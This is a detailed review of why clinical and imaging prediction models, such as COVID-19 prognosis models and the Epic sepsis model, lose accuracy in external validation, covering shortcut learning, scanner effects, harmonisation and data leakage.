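Here *p* is the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who acts at a risk of 20% accepts four false alarms for each correct one, so a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct one. If a model raises 48 correct and 48 false alarms among 300 patients, its net benefit is 0.16 − 0.16 × 0.25, or 0.12. If 60 of the 300 have the outcome, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.20 − 0.80 × 0.25, or 0, the same as treating nobody.

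No model tested in London had a consistently higher net benefit than oxygen saturation alone for predicting deterioration, or age alone for predicting death. This was true even though Gupta and colleagues had first recalibrated every model to the London patients, which largely removed the models' calibration errors. They recommended none of the models for routine use.

Missing laboratory data were the main weakness of the study. Doctors had measured lactate dehydrogenase, a marker of tissue damage, in only 45% of the patients, and D-dimer, a marker of clotting, in 37%. Several models need one or the other, so the team estimated the missing values statistically. The results were similar when the team used only patients with complete data. Because the study covered a single hospital, it also could not measure how much a model's performance varies from place to place.

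### Eight models in 18 countries

de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, addressed that question with records of nearly 47,000 hospital patients, about 16,400 of whom died. The records came from 27 sites, where a site could be a hospital, a patient cohort or a whole country. The share of patients who died ranged from 4% at a Brazilian hospital to 47% at Tongji Hospital in China.

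The team tested eight models that predict death. They calculated each model's performance separately at every site that had recorded the model's predictors, then averaged the results across sites. They also calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result at a new site would probably fall. This interval is wider than the confidence interval for the average because it also accounts for differences between sites.

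Four models had an average AUC above 0.70:

| | 4C Mortality Score | K. Wang, clinical model | Xie | Hu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites in the re-test | 6 | 24 | 9 | 16 |
| Developers' AUC, development data | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Developers' AUC, validation data | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Average AUC in the re-test | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Likely AUC at a new site | 0.72–0.86 | 0.63–0.87 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.41–0.92 |
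| Calibration slope | 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Likely ratio at a new site | 0.21–2.39 | 0.23–1.89 | 0.21–4.28 | 0.15–2.48 |

A developer's own external validation can overstate a model's performance. Xie and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.98 in theirs, but their model averaged 0.75 across the nine sites in the re-test.

The 4C Mortality Score was the only one of the four whose AUC did not fall. The British consortium that built the 4C deterioration model developed the score using patients from 260 hospitals, whereas the other three models were developed using Chinese patients early in the pandemic. The variety of hospitals may explain why the score transferred well, although one success cannot prove it. A Birmingham team also tested the score in *Development and external validation of prognostic models for COVID-19*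 and found an AUC of 0.753, close to the 0.767 in the score's original validation.

Case mix alone cannot explain the other three models' results. Their calibration slopes, between 0.32 and 0.50, mean that the predicted risks were too extreme, as happens with overfitting. Xie's model predicted almost the right number of deaths overall, but only because its overestimates for high-risk patients offset its underestimates for low-risk ones.

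Even the 4C score needs local adjustment. For every 100 deaths it predicts, the prediction interval for actual deaths runs from 21 to 239. De Jong and colleagues advise hospitals to update the intercept and slope of any of these models before use. The patients in their study fell ill before April 2021, mostly before vaccination, so the predicted risks are probably too high for later patients.

The two re-tests are not fully independent. Gupta's 411 London patients make up one of de Jong's 27 sites, which may partly explain why both studies found similar AUCs for Xie's and Hu's models. One of de Jong's co-authors, Bello-Chavolla, had developed one of the eight models. There is little sign that this helped the model, whose average AUC was below 0.70.

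### What the re-tests mean for CT models

Gupta and colleagues left out models that need CT because their hospital did not routinely scan COVID-19 patients, and de Jong and colleagues excluded all imaging algorithms. Two of the London models included a chest X-ray score among other predictors. Their AUCs for deterioration were 0.72 and 0.70, lower than that of oxygen saturation alone. However, results from a radiologist's rough grading of an X-ray are weak evidence of how well a CT network can perform.

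CT models are also harder for outsiders to re-test. Anyone with patient records can apply a published regression formula with four predictors, but a radiomics model requires the original scans, the same method of outlining the lung and the same feature software, and a deep network requires the trained network. Most of the evidence on CT models therefore comes from their own developers. In one of the few outside tests, the AUC of MUM3, a model based on age and lung damage, fell to 0.68.

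The results for clinical models are a reason to be cautious about the small falls in performance that CT developers report. A model with hundreds of candidate features has more opportunity to overfit than one with four blood tests, and differences between scanners add a source of error that doesn't affect a predictor such as age. But lung damage on a scan is a direct sign of the disease, so it may transfer better than some blood tests. The re-tests included no CT models, so they can't settle whether CT models transfer better or worse than clinical ones.

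The London study also suggests that CT developers should compare their models with oxygen saturation alone, testing both on the same patients at a new hospital. Oxygen saturation had an AUC of 0.76 in London, compared with 0.79 for AI-severity at Gustave Roussy and 0.74 for the French regression tested in Belgium and Germany. These figures come from different patients, so they do not show whether oxygen saturation predicts as well as a CT model.

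### How far scores fall in other fields

Surveys of other kinds of model give a rough idea of what to expect. Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues followed up 127 new risk models and found external tests of 32 (*External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, 2015). Wessler, Nelson and colleagues collected the published tests of models for heart disease and stroke (*External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, 2021). Several of the same researchers then ran their own tests on patient records from clinical trials (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, 2022). For medical imaging, Yu, Mohajer and Eng compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms (*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, 2022).

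| Survey | Models with an external test | Starting point | External result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siontis and colleagues | 32 risk models | Development study | Median change in AUC of −0.05 |
| Wessler and colleagues | 556 cardiovascular models | Development data | Median AUC of 0.73, down from 0.77 |
| Gulati and colleagues | 104 cardiovascular models | Development data | Median AUC of 0.64, down from 0.76 |
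| Yu and colleagues | 86 imaging algorithms | Internal performance | 49% fell by at least 0.05 and 24% by at least 0.10 |

A fall in performance measured from development data may overstate the loss relative to a proper internal validation, because performance on development data can be optimistic. The figures from Yu and colleagues are closer to a comparison of internal and external validation, but they concern diagnosis rather than prognosis and combine different performance measures.

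In the imaging survey, 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%) performed worse externally. The abstract of the Wessler survey also gives 81% for cardiovascular models, but this appears to be a mistake. According to the text, the AUC was lower than in development in 795 tests and equal or higher in 352, which makes 69%. A figure of 81% would also contradict the survey's quartiles, which show an improvement in at least a quarter of the tests.

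Results for individual models varied much more than these averages. Researchers have tested the Logistic EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, 94 times, and its AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.90. Some of that spread is due to chance, because a typical test in the survey had only 68 events.

### Why the averages may be too high or too low

Case mix had a large effect in the Gulati study because clinical trials admit patients by strict criteria, so their patients differ less in risk than those at an ordinary hospital. The median case-mix-corrected AUC, calculated by assuming that the predicted risks are correct for the trial patients, was 0.68.

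They attribute about half of the fall from 0.76 to 0.64 to case mix. The share calculated from the three medians is about two-thirds, but the medians do not all cover the same tests, because many developers had not reported an AUC. By either estimate, wrong predictions account for a fall of roughly 0.04 to 0.06, close to the median in the Siontis survey. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina), the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the corrected figure was 0.71, so nearly all of the fall came from case mix.

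Models also tended to lose more discrimination when the test patients were less like the development patients. Wessler and colleagues had clinicians grade how closely each test population resembled the development population, by features such as setting, treatment and period. They measured losses as a share of the AUC's distance above 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.77 is a loss of 10%. The median loss was 4% in closely related populations, 9% in related ones and 17% in distantly related ones. Surveys that include more distant populations will therefore report larger average falls, even if the models are no worse.

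Publication bias can make the average drop in score too large or too small. Developers are more likely to publish a model with a high score, and high scores are partly luck, so some of the later drop would have occurred even in new patients at the same hospital. This inflates the average. But developers can also leave out a poor external result, which lowers it.

Wessler and colleagues provide some evidence of the second effect. On their scale, tests in the same article as the model gave results about 10 percentage points better than tests by unconnected authors, or almost 0.03 for a model with an AUC of 0.77. Adjusting for patient similarity and other study features reduced the difference to 5.5 points (confidence interval −0.8 to 11.9). Developers thus seem to get better results partly because they test on more similar patients, and it is unclear how much selective reporting adds. In the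 smaller Siontis survey, the median fall was 0.04 when the testers included some of the developers and 0.05 when they did not.

All these averages exclude models that nobody has tested, which made up 58% of the cardiovascular models and 75% of those that Siontis and colleagues followed. The untested cardiovascular models had fewer events in their development data (a median of 144, against 198 for the tested ones), so they may be more overfitted and their performance might drop more when tested.

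An easy test set can also hide a drop in performance. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, describes a study from the Yu survey that used very straightforward breast ultrasound images for external testing. Yu and colleagues advise caution when an algorithm scores higher on external data than on internal data, since leakage or unrepresentative patients may explain the result.

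### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The older surveys predate many current models, since Wessler's literature search ended in 2017 and Yu's in April 2021. Newer reviews contain few paired results.

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies of CT and MRI diagnosis, published from 2022 to mid-2025, that had both internal and external tests. Only six met their criteria. They report a median fall in AUC of about 0.03 from internal to external tests, with a range of 0.01 to 0.04, but only four of the six studies gave an AUC for both.

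They also conclude that specificity falls most, by up to 24 percentage points. That figure comes from one study of neck fractures, in which specificity fell from 94% to 70% in older patients. In the other three studies that reported specificity, it rose in two and fell by one percentage point in the third. The small average fall may be real progress or a result of which studies met the criteria, and six studies are too few to tell which.

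Several recent reviews seem to show little or no fall in AUC between internal and external validation. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* gives an average AUC of 0.83 for internal validation and 0.87 for external validation. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* gives 0.81 and 0.83 for recurrence of facial nerve pain after surgery. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* gives 0.84 and 0.83.

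The internal and external averages mostly come from different models. Only six of the 30 colitis studies ran both kinds of test, and the external average for nerve pain comes from two studies. Suppose five models score 0.90 internally and five score 0.75, and only the better five are tested externally, where each scores 0.05 lower. The internal average is 0.825 and the external average is 0.85, so performance appears to improve even though every externally tested model scored lower than it did internally.

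Independent re-tests remain rare. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) covers 1,063 studies. Of these, 45% used only internal validation, and just two were devoted entirely to testing an existing model.

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* reports a smaller fall in AUC for intensive care models than its authors expected from earlier work. They suggest that AUC may be too insensitive to show the full loss of performance. They cite a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which the organisers also scored whether each warning came at a useful time. At a new hospital, the AUC fell only slightly, but the predictions got a worse timing score than making no predictions would have.

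## Experiments that isolate why performance drops

When a model moves from one hospital to another, the patients, scanners, treatments and record-keeping all change at once, so a lower score alone can't show which change caused the drop. Several teams have therefore run experiments that change one of these factors and keep the rest fixed. Few of these experiments concern CT prognosis, and the clearest ones on shortcuts concern diagnosis from chest X-rays. Some of those shortcuts cannot arise in COVID-19 prognosis, because every patient has the disease.

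### Networks that recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested the networks externally on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at each of the other two systems.

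A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two systems combined. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 probably came from telling the two systems apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the images show, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the same combined test set.

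Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

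This shows that a network could use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia. To find out whether it did, the team drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospital systems. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two systems varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
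| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital gave no information about pneumonia, and the internal and external AUCs were nearly the same. The more the rates differed, the higher the network's internal AUC was, but its AUC in Indiana did not improve. The number of patients and the overall pneumonia rate were the same in all five groups, so neither can explain the pattern. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain it either, because the internal AUCs come from held-out patients. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the internal rise, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for its AUCs of 0.641 (0.55 to 0.73) and 0.732 (0.65 to 0.82) overlap.

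A CT prognosis model can also learn to predict death partly from signs of which hospital a scan came from. This can happen when developers pool hospitals with different death rates and split the patients at random, as Shiri and colleagues did in their main analysis of 19 centres. A model developed at a single hospital, such as AI-severity, cannot learn this shortcut.

A model can still pick up differences within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The team noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%).

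This second kind of shortcut is more worrying for prognosis. If a hospital scans its sickest patients on a machine next to intensive care, anything in the image that identifies the machine will predict death. Breathing tubes and monitoring leads would also predict death, and would do so at nearly every hospital. A model that relied on them could therefore pass an external test while only detecting that a patient is very ill, which doctors already know.

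### Infected and uninfected patients from different collections

Many early COVID-19 X-ray studies took images of infected patients from one public collection and images of uninfected patients from another. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) tested whether a network could tell such collections apart with most of the lungs hidden. They used 144 COVID-19 images uploaded by doctors around the world and three collections of images from other patients. They covered the centre of each image with a black square, then trained a network to identify which collection the image came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections and 0.999 for some. A high score on such data is therefore no evidence that a model has detected an infection.

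In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni kept the lungs hidden and trained the network to separate the COVID-19 images from two of the other collections. They then tested it on new COVID-19 images and the third collection. A fair test would have given an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 when the third collection came from the NIH, 0.62 when it was CheXpert, a large collection, and 0.36 to 0.42 when it consisted of children's X-rays. The network had learned what its two training collections looked like and labelled nearly everything else, including the children's X-rays, as COVID-19.

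*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that most published papers took their images without COVID-19 from one collection of children's chest x-rays. The children were 1 to 5 years old and came from a hospital in Guangzhou. The infected patients were adults, so a network could score almost perfectly by recognising a small chest. An external test would reveal this problem only if its uninfected patients were also adults.

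This problem can't arise in quite the same form in prognosis, because the patients who died and the patients who survived come from the same hospital records. A prognosis network may well detect age, as the one in AI-severity did, but older patients really are at higher risk. The drawback is that this duplicates information the hospital already has on file.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, looked for the specific marks that such models use. They trained networks on a typical combination: 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH images without COVID-19. On images from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The team checked several explanations other than shortcuts:

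- Perhaps the network was too complex. A smaller network and a logistic regression had just as large a gap.
- Perhaps it suffered from learning 14 other findings alongside COVID-19. Training it on COVID-19 alone made no difference.
- Perhaps the task had changed, because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients may have had clear lungs. The gap remained when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

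The researchers then edited the images. When they swapped the left/right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the infected patient and rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tend to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These edits show that the networks used these features, but because the figures come from individual images, they don't measure how much of the AUC depended on them.

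Collecting both groups in one region did not prevent the drop in performance. Networks trained on the Valencia images also did well internally and badly on the first dataset. One research team had published both Spanish collections, but they differed in date and in the hospitals they covered.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that an external test can miss some shortcuts. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the new and familiar hospitals, the score of a model that uses it will not drop on the external test. Beam direction is a risk in X-ray prognosis because staff usually take the picture from the front when a patient is too ill to stand. CT has no equivalent choice of view, so it removes that shortcut, but tubes and leads can still act as shortcuts.

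### Scanner settings and radiomic features

Scanner differences can worsen a model's performance even when they are unrelated to the outcome, because they change the predictors. The CT experiments on this effect were done on lung nodules and tumours, but the same physics applies to COVID-19 scans.

A CT scanner records raw measurements that software turns into images. Staff choose the slice thickness and the reconstruction kernel, a filter that makes the image sharper or smoother. Erdal, Demirer and colleagues (2020), in *Are quantitative features of lung nodules reproducible at different CT acquisition*, took the raw data from 23 patients' scans and produced 320 versions of each, using four radiation doses (three simulated), ten kernels and eight thicknesses. All versions of a scan showed the same nodule at the same moment, so any difference between them came from the settings.

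The team computed 28 texture features and tested whether they differed significantly between versions. The setting with the thickest slices, the smoothest kernel and the full dose agreed best with the others, but in only 24% of comparisons. The worst setting agreed in less than 3%. Switching between two fairly smooth kernels, with everything else fixed, did not significantly change 55% of the features.

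Nodule volume was much more stable. Its average ranged from 4% below the overall mean with 5 mm slices to 2% above it with 1.5 mm slices. A prognosis model that uses the volume of damaged lung should therefore transfer better than one that uses texture. But the harm to texture models is probably smaller than this experiment suggests, because a feature can change significantly with the kernel and still rank patients in much the same order. All the scanners were made by Siemens, so the experiment didn't test differences between makers.

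Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of CT Scan Parameters on the Measurement of CT Radiomic*, removed biological variation by scanning an artificial chest containing balls of known density. For the denser balls, 19 of 20 features changed with the reconstruction algorithm and 18 changed with the dose. In an experiment cited in *Data harmonisation for information fusion in digital healthcare*, only 15.2% of features were reproducible between soft and sharp kernels. Small changes in slice thickness may matter less. *Radiomics as a personalized medicine tool in lung cancer* describes a study in which features from 1.25 mm and 2.5 mm slices were comparable, but both differed from those at 5 mm. In *Impact of slice thickness on reproducibility of CT radiomic features*, shape features were the most reproducible group, at 57.1%.

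The outline around the damaged area is another source of error. In *Reproducibility of radiomics for deciphering tumor phenotype with imaging*, patients had two scans, and for one small tumour the second outline included part of a nearby blood vessel. That tumour reduced the agreement between scans for one texture feature from 0.76 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on average density stayed at 0.98. COVID-19 damage often has blurred edges, so it is probably harder to outline consistently.

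### How ComBat removes differences between hospitals

ComBat is a statistical method, originally from genetics, that adjusts features so that their distributions match across hospitals. Researchers call this harmonisation. Da-ano, Masson and colleagues (2020), in *Performance comparison of modified ComBat for harmonization of radiomic features*, describe how it works for radiomics. For each feature:

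1. Estimate the overall mean and standard deviation across all hospitals, and the effect of any covariates, such as age, whose influence should remain.
2. Standardise each patient's value: *z* = (value − overall mean − covariate effect) / overall standard deviation.
3. Find the mean and standard deviation of *z* at each hospital. These estimates are noisy when a hospital has few patients, so ComBat pulls them towards that hospital's typical shift across all the features.
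4. Remove the hospital's shift and scale, then return to the original units: corrected value = overall standard deviation × (*z* − hospital mean) / hospital standard deviation + overall mean + covariate effect.

Suppose a texture feature has an overall mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and there are no covariates. A patient at hospital F has a value of 71, so *z* is (71 − 50)/10 = 2.1. If *z* at F has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the corrected score is (2.1 − 0.9)/1.2 = 1, and the corrected value is 50 + 10 × 1 = 60.

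Horng, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized ComBat harmonization methods for radiomic features with multi-modal distributions*, tested ComBat on two public lung CT datasets, with features from two software packages. The table gives the percentage of features whose distributions differed significantly by scanner maker or by kernel:

| Dataset and software | Maker, before | Maker, after | Kernel, before | Kernel, after |
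|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung3, PyRadiomics | 61% | 28% | 43% | 25% |
| Lung3, CaPTk | 48% | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Radiogenomics, PyRadiomics | 44% | 36% | 69% | 29% |
| Radiogenomics, CaPTk | 20% | 51% | 42% | 43% |

ComBat helped with one package but made little difference or made matters worse with the other. Horng and colleagues attribute the poor results to features whose distributions have two peaks, because ComBat assumes a single bell-shaped distribution. When they used the features to predict survival, the c statistics ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 before ComBat removed the effect of contrast dye and from 0.55 to 0.63 afterwards, with overlapping confidence intervals. These results came from cross-validation, so they don't show how much ComBat helps at a new hospital.

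ComBat also cannot separate scanner effects from real differences between patients. If F's patients have more lung damage, ComBat removes some of that difference unless the covariates include severity. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) adds that ComBat cannot align two groups correctly when a covariate such as age affects the feature more strongly in one group than in the other.

### Harmonising the training and test patients together

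Correcting F's features with ComBat requires their mean and standard deviation at F, which are calculated from the test patients. Da-ano and colleagues harmonised data from cervical cancer patients in Brest, Nantes and Montreal together, then trained models on the Brest patients and tested them on the other two groups. Prediction improved with harmonisation. Varghese, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting clinical outcomes in COVID-19 using radiomics on chest radiographs*, object that test data treated this way are no longer independent, and that this may be why ComBat appears to improve accuracy.

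How much this matters depends on which data the developers use from the test patients. If they use only the feature values, hospital F could do the same by collecting a batch of its own scans before using the model. The test is then fair for the model with this local adjustment, but a hospital that skips the adjustment should expect a lower score.

Developers may enter the outcome as a covariate so that ComBat does not erase real differences between hospitals with high and low death rates. Doing this for test patients is an error, because their corrected features then depend on whether they died, which nobody knows when making a prediction. *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) found that this kind of leakage drove ComBat's apparent benefits when outcomes were unevenly spread across sites. Its proposed alternative, PrettYharmonize, harmonises the data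 under different pretended outcomes and learns from the differences between the results. It performed about as well as the leaking methods without using the test patients' true outcomes.

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* repeats the usual advice to fit the harmonisation on training data only. That works for a random split of scans from hospitals A to E, but those training data cannot be used to estimate the shift at hospital F. F's features stay uncorrected unless someone supplies scans from F. If F does, a variant of ComBat that Da-ano and colleagues tested can shift its values to match a chosen reference hospital, so the developers do not have to change a model fitted on the reference hospital's data.

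Varghese and colleagues avoided ComBat in their study, which predicted outcomes from the X-rays of 167 COVID-19 patients at three hospitals. When they repeated the analysis using only features that had been stable across scanners in earlier tests on artificial objects, accuracy was similar. They also argue that cross-validation with the hospitals mixed together cancels out hospital-specific effects, but the experiment by Zech and colleagues contradicts this. When outcome rates differ between hospitals, mixing them puts the same shortcut in the training and test sets, which raises the score.

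### Slices of one patient in both training and test sets

A CT scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look almost alike. If developers pool the slices from all patients and split them at random, most test slices have a near-copy in the training set. A network can then recognise the patient and output the label it learned in training.

*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* tested three networks that separated people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. Splitting the data by slice instead of by patient raised accuracy by 40–55% on small datasets and 25–45% on larger ones. The researchers then assigned the labels to people at random, so the networks had nothing about disease to learn. Accuracy was 95% when they split by slice and 50%, the level expected by chance, when they split by patient.

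*Biased Deep Learning Methods in Detection of COVID-19 Using CT Images* describes the same comparison for COVID-19 diagnosis. Even simple networks did about as well as the leading published models when the data were split by slice, but every model's performance fell drastically when the data were split by patient.

This problem applies fully to prognosis too, since all of a patient's slices share one outcome. It affects only models that treat slices, or separate areas of damage, as individual cases. It therefore doesn't affect AI-severity and the STOIC models, which made one prediction per patient, or the model by Duan and colleagues, who used one slice from each patient. A model with this fault that does badly at hospital F would do just as badly on new patients at the hospital where its developers trained it, so the change of hospital is not the cause.

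### The same measurements, a different relationship

A model can also fail because the same measurements imply a different outcome at the new hospital, a change in P(*y* | *x*). In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) tried to isolate this cause using intensive care records. Their model estimated a patient's average systolic blood pressure during the stay from data such as heart rate, temperature and blood tests. They trained it on 7,167 stays in the MIMIC-III database and tested it on 1,060 patients from eICU.

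They scored it with R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model / squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that does no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

| | 22 features | 16 features recorded in both databases |
|---|---|---|
| Internal R² | 0.248 | 0.214 |
| External R² | −0.024 | −0.115 |
| Internal error (mmHg) | 14.8 | 15.3 |
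| External error (mmHg) | 18.7 | 17.3 |

The team had filled in six of the 22 features with median values from MIMIC-III because they were not available in eICU. That alone could have caused the drop, so they built a second model from the 16 features available in both databases. Its R² still fell below zero, which means the missing features cannot fully explain the drop.

Azam and Singh also conclude that the second model transferred worse than the first, but their figures do not support this. The second model had a lower external error, and its error rose by 13%, compared with 26% for the first. The R² and the error together imply that blood pressure had a standard deviation of about 18.5 mmHg in the first external test and 16.4 mmHg in the second, so the two tests probably used different patients. Within MIMIC-III, predicting the average for everyone would have given an error of about 17.2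 mmHg, only 2 mmHg more than the 16-feature model's, so a modest increase in error was enough to push R² below zero.

The team then tried to repair the model by giving more weight to MIMIC-III patients who resembled those in eICU. R² was still −0.141, so differences in the patients' recorded characteristics are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. Recalibration raised R² from −0.170 to 0.024, which the team counts as a failure. However, they describe fitting the recalibration to MIMIC-III patients. If eICU patients simply had higher or lower blood pressure than MIMIC-III patients with the same measurements, recalibrating on eICU outcomes might have improved R² much more.

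The size of the drop is weak evidence about CT prognosis, because the model used no images and estimated a current measurement instead of a future event. But the design would transfer well to CT models. Developers could refit one using only predictors that both hospitals measure in the same way, then check whether its performance still drops. AI-severity underestimated risk at Gustave Roussy, which gives some reason to expect a drop even then.

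## Prediction models already in use at hospitals

Some prediction models run continuously at hundreds of hospitals, so researchers can test them on far more patients than any COVID-19 CT study has collected. Two of the best documented come from Epic Systems, an American company whose electronic record software had 41% of the US inpatient market in 2025, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The Epic Sepsis Model predicts sepsis, and the Epic Deterioration Index predicts events such as intensive care or death, both without using scans. Hospitals were using both models widely before independent researchers had tested them properly.

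### The Epic Sepsis Model

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released its first sepsis model, a regression fitted to records from three health care organisations. The model gives each patient a regularly updated score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on 27,697 of their hospital's patients across 38,455 stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%), and the model's AUC was 0.63.

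At an alert threshold of 6, within the range that Epic recommends, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Of the flagged stays, 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and in most of those doctors gave antibiotics on time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late, one for every 38 stays flagged.

These figures count one alert per stay. If doctors had reassessed patients every time the score exceeded 6, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

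The AUC fell partly because the definition of sepsis changed, and not only because the model was tested at a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh considers this definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he does not call Epic's analysis wrong.

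A later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's AUC from the study's authors. The AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The two lowest came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common (12% of encounters), and the two highest from hospitals where it occurred in 4% and 5% of encounters.

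The Epic sepsis model performed worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. Case mix could also explain the pattern, since patients who are all very ill differ less in risk.

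Warnings could also come too late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still ran the first version.

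Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) reported those figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and compared the sites at whichever threshold detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
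| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the first version at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital cannot safely use another's threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases.

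The last row of the table matters to any hospital considering the model because, at Michigan, the model could give no reliable warning for nearly a third of all sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time.

All four health systems had tuned the model on their own earlier patients, so testing it there was closer to temporal than to external validation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned versions.

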